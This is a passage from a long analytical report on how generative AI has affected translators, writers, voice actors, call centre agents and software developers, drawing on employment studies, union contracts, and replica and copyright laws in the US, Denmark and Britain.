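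Screenwriters can bargain because of how studios hire them. A writer may work for a studio for ten weeks and never return, much like a copywriter on an assignment. But under the union's contract the writer usually works as an employee, and the studio owns the script from the start. American playwrights chose instead to keep the copyright in their plays and license them to theatres, so the law treats them as independent, and their organisation, the Dramatists Guild, can't bargain as a union does. Novelists are in the same position. The Authors Guild (2026) reported 17,500 members and said that AI advocacy dominated its work in 2025, but it can't negotiate minimum payments with publishers.

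#### The European guidelines of 2022

In September 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many freelancers bargain together without breaking EU competition law. They apply to the "solo self-employed", people who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. Three groups can make collective agreements because the Commission considers them comparable to employees:

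- people who earn at least half of their work income from one buyer
- people who do the same work as a buyer's employees, side by side with them
- people who work through digital platforms that organise their work

The Commission also won't act against agreements between other solo freelancers and a buyer with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets, since an individual has little power against such a company. A Spanish subtitler with eight clients could therefore join colleagues to bargain with a large agency, but the guidelines would not cover a deal with a four-person agency that turns over €1 million.

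The guidelines cover pay and working conditions that freelancers agree with a buyer, but not price lists they fix among themselves. They also bind only the Commission, so a national court could rule differently. Some countries had already changed their laws. In Ireland, the competition authority stopped the actors' union from agreeing voice-over fees with advertising agencies in 2004, and in 2017 parliament exempted voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists.

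Allowing freelancers to bargain collectively doesn't oblige agencies to negotiate with them. Many European translators have been able to bargain together since 2022, and agencies have kept cutting their rates. The law is an obstacle in the United States, but removing it would probably not be enough while agencies can find another post-editor in another country by the next morning.

### Whether early bargaining protected jobs

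Supporters of bargaining point to the terms unions have won. Crabtree-Ireland told a union summit that bargaining had been the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI, according to Fortune. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief published with the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, argues that unions have already secured protections against job displacement and asks Congress to make bargaining easier. The opposing view is that contracts protect the people who still get hired while the amount of work shrinks or moves elsewhere.

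Employment in film and television has shrunk. The WGA counted 3,138 writing jobs on series that aired in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 on series that aired the next season, a fall of 42%. Dividing these totals by the number of series helps show why.

| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
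| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Almost all of the lost writing jobs were lost because studios made fewer series. If studios had been replacing writers with AI, each series should have employed fewer of them. The number of writers per series did fall by 8%, but it was about as low in 2019–20, before any of these tools existed. Junior jobs fell somewhat more (46%) than the most senior ones (40%).

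The union blames the slump on the decline of cable television, investors' demands that streaming services make a profit after years of heavy spending, and the strike, which shortened the season. It does not list AI as a cause. The union had a reason to blame the studios for the strike, but Meredith Stiehm, then president of its western branch, told NPR in 2024 that orders kept falling after everyone returned to work, Michigan Public reported. Deadline's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time* reports that 27% fewer members of that branch had any earnings in 2025 than in 2022, the peak year.

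The strikes also cost the strikers income. Writers' total earnings fell by $603 million, or about 32%, in 2023, according to TheWrap (2024), although the slump caused some of that decline. Few freelancers in the other four occupations could go five months without income to win a contract clause about the future.

#### Work that moved away

Some of the work went abroad. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarises a report that several Hollywood unions commissioned. The share of major studios' films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 66% to 54%, while the share of cast and crew who worked on such films fell from 72% to 43%. The share of cast and crew fell much more, probably because the productions that left were big or those that stayed got smaller. For television, the share of episodes fell from 96% to 70%, and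 the share of cast and crew from 86% to 58%.

Los Angeles has suffered most visibly. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that film production in the county fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and that entertainment employment is down by more than a third from its peak. The decline continued in the third quarter of 2026 despite a sharp rise in productions supported by California's expanded tax credit. FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the area, counted 4,171 days of location shooting that quarter (*On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%*, 2026).

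These figures can't show that union contracts drove the work away. Higher American wages do give producers a reason to film elsewhere, but so do foreign tax credits and exchange rates. Britain and Canada, two of the main competitors, also have performers' unions. The AI clauses are an especially unlikely cause, since they raise costs only for producers who want to use AI in the ways they restrict. Production spending has also been falling internationally, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026), so part of the work disappeared rather than moving elsewhere.

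#### Who the contracts protect

Human earnings depend on the rate of pay, the share of work done by humans, and the total volume of work. The Hollywood contracts protect the rate and, less firmly, the human share, but they do almost nothing to protect total volume, which accounts for writers' largest losses so far.

Screenwriters' earnings fit the rival view quite well. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of screenwriters working in the first nine months of the year fell by 15%, from 1,947 to 1,651, but their total earnings fell by only 6%. Average earnings per working screenwriter therefore rose by 10%, slightly more than inflation, from about $183,000 to $202,000. Part of that rise may be because lower-paid writers stopped getting work, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise.

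The writers' health plan shows the same division. A writer can qualify for a year's cover by earning the union minimum for one hour-long network episode, currently $46,759. From July 2027 the threshold will be 10% above that minimum, so a single script at the minimum rate will no longer be enough. Writers who fall below the threshold can use saved points to stay covered between jobs. Ten points now provide a year on the main plan, but from 2027 they will provide seven and a half months, and writers will need to earn $200,000 in a year to get a new point. These changes will most hurt writers with irregular work, who have the greatest need for saved points.

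Still, the union had no painless alternative. Contributions had fallen because there were fewer jobs, while the plan's costs had risen 13% a year since 2019. The companies agreed to contribute $280 million of new money over four years. Without that money, writers with irregular work would probably have lost more.

There is little evidence on whether the AI rules have saved any jobs. August said before the 2026 talks that the 2023 protections had held and that studios weren't trying to replace writers with AI. The contract may be the reason, or AI scripts may not have been good enough for studios to fight over them. Copywriters, who had no such contract, lost work within months of ChatGPT's release, but their clients were also much easier to satisfy.

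Better evidence of the contracts' effect may come from micro-dramas, which the main contracts barely cover. These are very short, cheap serials that people watch on their phones. If a major studio makes one now, actors negotiate their own rates and many of the usual terms don't apply, according to the Association of Talent Agents. Under the 2026 deal, SAG-AFTRA can ask for talks if studios start making them on more than an experimental basis, but if the talks fail it can only publish recommendations. If synthetic performers become common in micro-dramas but stay rare in the same studios' ordinary series, that will be much stronger evidence that the contracts made the difference, even though some of the gap could arise because viewers expect less from a show on their phone.

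## Whether the same pattern appears in larger occupations

The United States has about 2.75 million customer service representatives, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), against fewer than 74,000 interpreters and translators. If what happened to translators, copywriters, illustrators and voice actors is a guide to larger occupations, call centres, software teams and offices should show the same pattern:

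- Freelancers and other outside workers lose work before employees do.
- New entrants lose their first jobs.
- Pay falls before the number of workers does.
- Experience and reputation protect people less than expected.
- Buyers accept imperfect work if it is cheap enough.

Researchers have a lot of data on new entrants and pay, and very little on what buyers will accept.

### Call centres and other outside work

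Many companies buy customer service from outsourcing firms. An agent in Manila who answers calls for an American bank has a regular job, but the bank can end its contract with the outsourcing firm without dismissing any of its own staff, much as it can stop using a freelance copywriter. If outside workers lose work first, call centres should be among the first large employers to shrink.

The pattern has begun to appear in call centres. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings and in none of the 62 before them, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release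 it has stalled or shrunk while other office jobs have kept growing. A general slump would have hurt both. However, Revelio uses online professional profiles, which many agents may not keep up to date, so a 5% fall could partly reflect changes in how agents update them.

US official figures also show a fall, of 3.7% from 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023. The consultancy WDGC thinks the true fall is nearer 10%. Between 30% and 45% of American agents leave each year, so an employer can shrink without layoffs. If 30 of a company's 100 agents leave and it hires 25 replacements, its staff shrinks by 5%, and the loss falls on the five people it would otherwise have hired.

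The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees this partly as a correction of overambitious plans, because the old target would have needed growth of nearly 10% a year. Proposed American limits on offshoring may also be holding back expansion. Philippine employment can grow while the world total falls if companies are still moving calls there from richer countries. Rogelberg also reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (May 2026) that overseas call centre employment was rising.

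Agents who leave the work rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Companies' own staff seem to be doing better than outside workers. Kharazian and colleagues found that the US companies spending most on AI added customer service staff of their own. Those companies are mostly fast-growing, technical firms, so they are a poor match for the banks and airlines that use large call centres, but the contrast fits the idea that outside workers lose work first. Being an outside worker doesn't explain the losses by itself, though, because web developers on the freelance platforms gained work after ChatGPT's release while translators lost it.

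### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence on new entrants comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

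| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |

Occupations exposed to AI now employ 89 young workers for every 100 they employed in 2022, while the other occupations employ 110, which leaves the exposed occupations 19% behind. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment looks healthy.

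The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures fell in both sets of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether its chatbot Claude replaces or assists someone's work on a task in each conversation. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where replacement was common. In a comparison that included both kinds of use, only replacement was clearly linked to the losses.

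The 19% is less secure because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Controlling for this halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to nine, and left it only weakly significant. AI may be harming graduates more, since chatbots are good at what people learn from textbooks. Graduates may also be facing unrelated problems in the job market, such as the effects of disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

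The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was two points there, within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample, which leans towards large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference between the two estimates mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. They do not claim that AI caused the gap.

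### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating when ChatGPT arrived. Their paper, which first appeared in January 2026 and was revised in October, combines three kinds of data.

Frank and colleagues used US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to roughly estimate workers' risk of being out of work and on benefits. They divided the number of claimants in each state and broad occupational group by the number of workers. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in groups highly exposed to AI, such as computing, than in groups with little exposure, such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed groups levelled off, although a growing effect of AI should have pushed it higher.

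Unemployment claims don't cover graduates who have never had a job, so the researchers also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2013 to 2020 moved into the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI at nearly the same pace. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of these jobs, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates also got fewer of the better-paid jobs in general, which suggests a poor job market for graduates overall.

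Finally, they used three million course syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs sooner and earned more. If AI had made those skills worthless, these graduates should have done worse. However, the effects are small, the syllabi stop in 2017, and students choose their own courses.

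Frank and colleagues suggest several other causes, all present by early 2022. Interest rates began to rise, technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring, and a tax change required American firms to deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners.

The paper is a strong objection to any study that treats November 2022 as the moment AI began to affect jobs, but a weaker one to the payroll findings. The steady unemployment claims are compatible with those findings, because graduates who aren't hired usually cannot claim benefits. The LinkedIn profiles do include graduates, but they cover only jobs that started by December 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since then.

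Brynjolfsson and colleagues' longer series also helps reconcile the two accounts. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, up to late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took young workers in those occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. Interest rates cannot easily explain a gap that kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

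The two teams also disagree about the role of interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rate accounts for the change in Frank and colleagues' data, but it rose sharply just as chatbots were spreading, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates in the past, and their estimate barely changed. Their measure of these reactions predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affect office work.

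A third study, by Tucker, used government data and found that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of this decline may have started earlier. Something other than AI probably started the decline in junior hiring, and AI may account for some of its worsening since. Frank and colleagues' argument weakens the studies of freelance platforms less, because work writing "About Us" pages and work building chatbots moved in opposite directions under the same interest rates.

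### Employers that use AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, so a more direct test is to compare employers and workers that use it with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks and marketing professionals. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

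Chatbot users did no better or worse than similar people who didn't use them, and the estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. Young Danes in exposed occupations lost ground, as their counterparts in the United States did, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies adopt AI and stop hiring juniors.

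About 40% of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, which makes the comparison less sharp. A firm might also hold back on hiring because it expects AI to improve, regardless of what its staff use now. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to doubt this, since employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities changed their beliefs but not their hiring plans. The pay records also leave out freelancers.

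Norwegian data extend later and show equally little effect on employment. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) found that private-sector employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed from October 2022 to February 2026. Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, whose data go back to 2015, found effects on young Norwegians too small to be statistically significant. However, Iacono saw signs that exposed occupations may become harder to enter, according to *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026).

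Kharazian and colleagues studied 21,559 US firms that used Ramp, with data from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those months. Over the next two years, the top third employed 10.2% more people than comparable firms that had yet to adopt AI, and 12% more in entry-level jobs. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change.

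The gains came mainly from the information sector. Growing firms buy more of everything, including AI, and comparing early adopters with later ones only partly corrects for this. The study, like the Danish one, also misses job losses that spread across firms. If a firm that uses AI heavily takes customers from a rival, its staff can grow while the two firms together employ fewer people.

### Pay in salaried jobs

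Freelancers' rates often fell while people stayed in the trade, but in salaried work the change appears in employment more than in pay. In the ADP records, base pay followed much the same path in jobs more and less exposed to AI, while young people's employment in the two groups diverged by about 20 points. Exposed workers who stayed with the same firm got slightly smaller rises than others, but young recruits' starting pay had no clear link to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up a larger part of income in many exposed jobs.

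The difference probably comes from how people agree on pay. A freelancer negotiates a new price for each job, while employers seldom cut the salary of someone who already works for them. An employer that needs less labour can leave a post empty, which hurts job applicants rather than current staff.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* uses data to August 2025 and estimates that weekly earnings in the more exposed occupations rose by $89 (in 2010 prices) after ChatGPT's release, while unemployment barely changed. Part of this gain may come from a change in the survey. Until April 2024 the survey capped recorded weekly earnings at $2,884, and afterwards it gave top earners the average for the highest-paid 3%. This change would raise the figures most for exposed occupations, because they pay more, and the sharpest rise came in 2024 and 2025.

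AI may also help some people move into better-paid work. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical jobs, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But people who change jobs often get a rise anyway, and too few moved to increase average earnings.

### Experience

On Upwork, freelancers with strong profiles have lost part of their advantage over other freelancers since ChatGPT's release, but experienced employees have mostly kept their jobs. In the ADP data, employment even rose slightly for workers over 40 in occupations where people used Claude mainly for assistance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge and supports what people learn through practice.

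A freelancer's reputation mainly assures strangers that the work will be competent, and AI has made competent work cheap. An experienced employee also knows the firm's customers and systems, which an outsider with a chatbot does not, but that knowledge is worth less to the next employer. Freelancers are always looking for their next job, so the closest match to an established copywriter is an experienced employee who has just been laid off. The ADP comparison gives little evidence of how easily such people find work, because payroll records mostly cover people who already have jobs. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whom Frank and colleagues cite, found that adverts for senior and junior posts in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates.

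Experience also seems to protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30.

### Imperfect work

Companies appear to have higher standards for customer service than for blog posts. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, only 20% of customer service leaders reported cutting staff because of AI. Gartner later predicted that half of the companies that made cuts would rehire by 2027, though they may rehire fewer people than they dismissed. Both figures come from DMG Consulting's *Will AI Help or Hurt Contact Center BPOs*.

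A wrong answer often leads a customer to call again or cancel their account, which costs the company money. But a customer who gives up and stops calling looks, in the company's records, much like one whose problem is solved. Companies that count only calls may therefore accept worse service than they realise, just as a publisher that can't read a translation may not realise it is poor.

Danish employers pay people to check AI output. About a third of the new tasks chatbots had created in the 11 occupations involved reviewing AI output or making sure it followed the rules, according to RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study. Salaried Danish workers took on these tasks with no measurable change in pay, whereas translators' rates fell because agencies treated checking as a cheaper product.

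### Developers and translators

Many translators were left proofreading AI output, while experienced software developers still decide what to build and how its parts should fit together. Employment figures partly support this contrast. The companies in the Ramp data that spent the most on AI hired more engineers, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on Danish developers' pay or hours.

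American developers have had a harder time, though it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Job adverts for them peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, which fits the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing occupations rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have played a part there. The gap for young workers barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing occupations, so it is not limited to developers.

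The contrast was clearest when AI completed lines of code and a person did the rest. Models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If the length of the tasks they can handle keeps doubling every three months, in a year they will handle tasks 16 times as long. A developer who describes a feature to a model and gets it back finished is doing something close to post-editing, because she has to check work whose reasoning she did not follow.

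A software developer still has some advantages over a translator. She can run the program and its tests, which catch many errors without a line-by-line reading, though only errors that someone thought to test for. Companies may want far more software once it gets cheaper, while few need a second translation of the same manual. A salaried developer doesn't lose half her pay when the work takes half the time.

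These advantages are weakest for developers who work from detailed instructions. A freelancer who fixes bugs at a fixed price is already in much the same position as a subtitler. A developer who meets customers and works out what they need has more to do as code gets cheaper to produce, until models can do that work too. The Danish data end in 2024 and the Ramp data in February 2026, so neither shows much about what happens when models do most of a project alone.

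### What larger occupations are coming to share

The four early occupations combined conditions that few larger ones meet in full. The table gives a rough judgement for each group.

| | Early occupations | Call centre agents | Developers | Office staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer separate the work from the rest of the business? | Yes | Mostly | Often | Seldom |
| Can a buyer stop without dismissing anyone? | Usually | Yes, by ending a contract | Only with contractors | Only as people leave |
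| Do buyers want much more when the price falls? | Sometimes | Probably not | Probably | Varies |

AI systems that handle longer tasks are changing the answers in the first row. An office administrator might chase an invoice, book a trip and calm an angry supplier in one morning, and explaining each job to a chatbot could take longer than doing it. A system that can use the company's software and follow an invoice from arrival to payment saves much of that time.

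The second row is changing much less, and it affects how quickly losses can appear. A client can stop hiring a copywriter between one newsletter and the next. A call centre that loses 30% of its agents a year and replaces none would halve its staff in about two years, while an office that loses 10% a year would take almost seven. Even if AI could already do half the work in both, the office's losses would appear in official employment figures years after the call centre's, unless the office dismissed people.

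## The laws these occupations asked for and what they got

Laws can protect workers who have no union or employer, such as a subtitler with 20 clients. They can also bind people who never signed a contract with a performer, such as the maker of a video that copies a dead actor's voice. Organisations of translators, writers, artists and performers have lobbied for such laws since generative AI spread. They have had the most success in seeking control over the use of a person's voice and face. They have won much less on payment for the use of their work in AI training, and few have asked legislators to limit how far AI can replace people.

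### What the organisations asked for

The fullest set of demands comes from Britain. In January 2026 the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers, the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' union Equity jointly published a report called *Brave New World?*. Together they represent more than 80,000 people, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Their demands form the acronym CLEAR, for consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and remuneration (Creative Boom, *Brave New World?*). The groups want the law to stop developers from training on creative work without permission and to guarantee fair pay for the work developers use, The Stage reported.

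The five organisations built their case on surveys of members who had lost work, but their demands mostly concern how developers make AI systems. If a publisher replaced an illustrator with a generator whose developer had licensed every picture at a fair price, the developer would have met the demands, and the illustrator would still have no commission. The organisations had a practical reason to argue this way, since their members already own copyrights but no British law gives a freelancer any claim to the next job. Licence fees would also make AI more expensive, which might slow replacement a little.

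SAG-AFTRA and the National Association of Voice Actors have concentrated on digital replicas. European literary translators' associations have asked publishers to label machine translations and governments to keep subsidies for human work, which comes closer to limiting the replacement of human translators. Copywriters have no organisation as influential as these, so as a group they have hardly asked for anything.

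### Tennessee and California

Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the ELVIS Act (short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) in March 2024, and it took effect that July. State law already let people control commercial use of their name and likeness, and the act extended that control to their voice, including a simulated voice that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. It also allows lawsuits against companies that supply software whose primary purpose is making unauthorised copies. That rule probably doesn't cover a general voice generator with many lawful uses.

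The condition that listeners can identify the voice suits singers better than narrators. Millions of people could recognise a country star in a fake song, but a narrator of company safety-training videos may have a voice that only her clients know, so she would have more trouble proving that a clone is identifiably hers.

California passed two laws that SAG-AFTRA had backed, both in force since January 2025. One of them, AB 2602, covers contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable for new performances if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union contract that covers replicas. A narrator who signed away her voice "for any purpose" without a lawyer or such a union contract can therefore escape the clause,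 but the same wording remains enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it for her. The law sets no minimum fee.

Under AB 1836, anyone who uses a replica of a dead performer in a film, programme or recording needs permission from whoever holds the rights, and owes at least $10,000 if they don't get it. News, satire and documentaries have exemptions.

### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no general federal right in a person's voice or face. The NO FAKES Act would create one. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the latest version with colleagues in May 2026. It was the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

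According to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), the bill would let people license their replicas only in writing, for specific uses and for no more than ten years while they are alive. Those limits would matter to performers who are given such clauses in a standard contract and cannot negotiate, as the German dubbing actors say happens to them with Netflix.

*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how people would enforce the right. They could sue whoever made or distributed an unauthorised replica, and any platform that hosted it knowing it was unauthorised. Instead of suing, they could demand that the platform remove the replica promptly. The person who posted it could object by filing a counter-notice, and the platform would restore the material if nobody sued within 14 days. Knowingly filing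 a false counter-notice would cost at least $25,000.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it another layer of internet censorship. Suppose someone posts a satirical video of a candidate ten days before an election, and the candidate demands its removal. The bill exempts parody, but a platform that misjudges the video risks liability, so it will probably take the video down. Even if the poster objects at once and nobody sues, the video could return after the vote. The sponsors added this counter-notice process to the 2026 version to protect free speech, but it is less useful for a topical joke than for a song or an advertisement.

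The bill has broad support but has not become law. An open letter from SAG-AFTRA members endorsing it drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. He cited free speech, including whether AI videos that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion might break the law (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*).

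Several technology companies support the NO FAKES Act. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsements from OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM alongside SAG-AFTRA, the voice actors' association, the Authors Guild, the AFL-CIO and the film studios' trade association. The bill requires little of AI developers. It does not regulate training or cover synthetic voices that do not copy a real person. The National Music Publishers' Association also endorsed the bill but said that creators need protection against unlicensed training as well.

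Companies would also get one national standard, because the bill would override future state laws on replicas. State laws that existed by 2 January 2025 would remain in force, including, according to Donaldson, the ELVIS Act. California's two laws took effect a day before that cut-off, so they appear safe as well. But performers' unions have won most of their American legislation in the states, and they could no longer seek new replica rules there.

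### Denmark's amendment

In 2025 the Danish government and six opposition parties agreed to protect people's faces and voices through copyright law. Together they held more than 80% of the seats in parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices*. The agreement's text, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, singles out performing artists, whom the parties expect to be hit hard because most people can now easily copy their voices and looks.

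Denmark's proposed copyright rules would protect everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without their consent, and would separately protect performers against imitations of their performances. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The protection would last for 50 years after a person's death, and people would use the EU's existing procedure for reporting illegal content to platforms (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

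The law is late despite that majority. Earlier versions were due to take effect at the end of March 2026 and then on 1 July. The government introduced the bill in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent.

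Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) raises a problem with the design. European law has traditionally treated a person's voice and image as part of their personality. If they become intellectual property, people may be able to transfer the rights to them, and studios could then ask voice actors for those rights in standard contracts.

British performers are still asking for their own law. At the end of November, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett were among the actors who urged the government to act on "malicious" deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

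### Labels for synthetic performers

Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer that they know is in an advertisement. The law covers synthetic performers that do not copy a real person. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if the work itself uses the synthetic performer in the same way. Audio advertisements are also exempt, so a company can replace the voice actor in a radio advertisement with a synthetic voice without disclosing it.

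The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, but it defines them as content that resembles existing people, places or events. An AI narrator's voice that doesn't resemble a real person's probably falls outside that definition. The act also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but this rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it. Product descriptions and company blogs therefore need no label.

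A label helps workers only if customers care about it. An advertiser who expects car buyers to dislike an artificial family in an advertisement has a reason to hire actors. Employees have to watch a safety video whether they like it or not, so a label gives the company less reason to hire actors for it.

| Measure | What it does | Does it cover a voice or face that copies nobody? | Status in December 2026 |
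|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Requires consent to copy a recognisable voice or likeness | No | In force |
| California, AB 2602 | Voids vague replica clauses if the performer had no lawyer or union | No | In force |
| California, AB 1836 | Requires permission for replicas of dead performers | No | In force |
| New York, advertising law | Requires a label | Yes, except in audio advertisements | In force |
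| US, NO FAKES Act | Would create a federal right over replicas | No | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor in September |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Would require consent to share realistic imitations | No | Bill, introduced in October |

### The British dispute over training

Illustrators and writers have more at stake in copyright law than in laws about voices. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, much as EU law already does. This would have moved the burden of acting from the developer to the artist. An illustrator can put an opt-out notice on her own website, but not on every magazine, shop and fan page that has posted her drawings. A copywriter who has assigned the copyright to a client can't opt out, because only the owner can.

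About 11,500 people and organisations answered the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88% said developers should need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. Campaigners encouraged people to respond, so the figures reflect how well creators had organised rather than public opinion.

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords backed her repeatedly, but the government used its Commons majority to remove the amendment each time, and the bill became law without it in June 2025. In her foreword to *Brave New World?*, Kidron accused the government of presiding over "one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history".

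Technology companies argued that getting consent for material from across the web is unworkable and that a strict British rule would only push developers abroad. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, said that if Britain alone required permission it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". OpenAI and Google disliked the government's plan too, because they wanted a broader exception.

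Clegg's warning has some merit, since developers can train elsewhere and sell the finished model in Britain. The stock library Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and in November 2025 the judge rejected its argument that the model was an infringing copy. But Clegg's point also counts against loosening the law, because if British copyright barely applies to training done abroad, an exception would give up creators' rights at home for little in return.

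The data act did require the government to report on the question. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Creators had stopped a change they feared, but they had not won disclosure or payment. The EU requires developers of general AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026, but neither rule requires payment.

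#### Creators who want easier licensing

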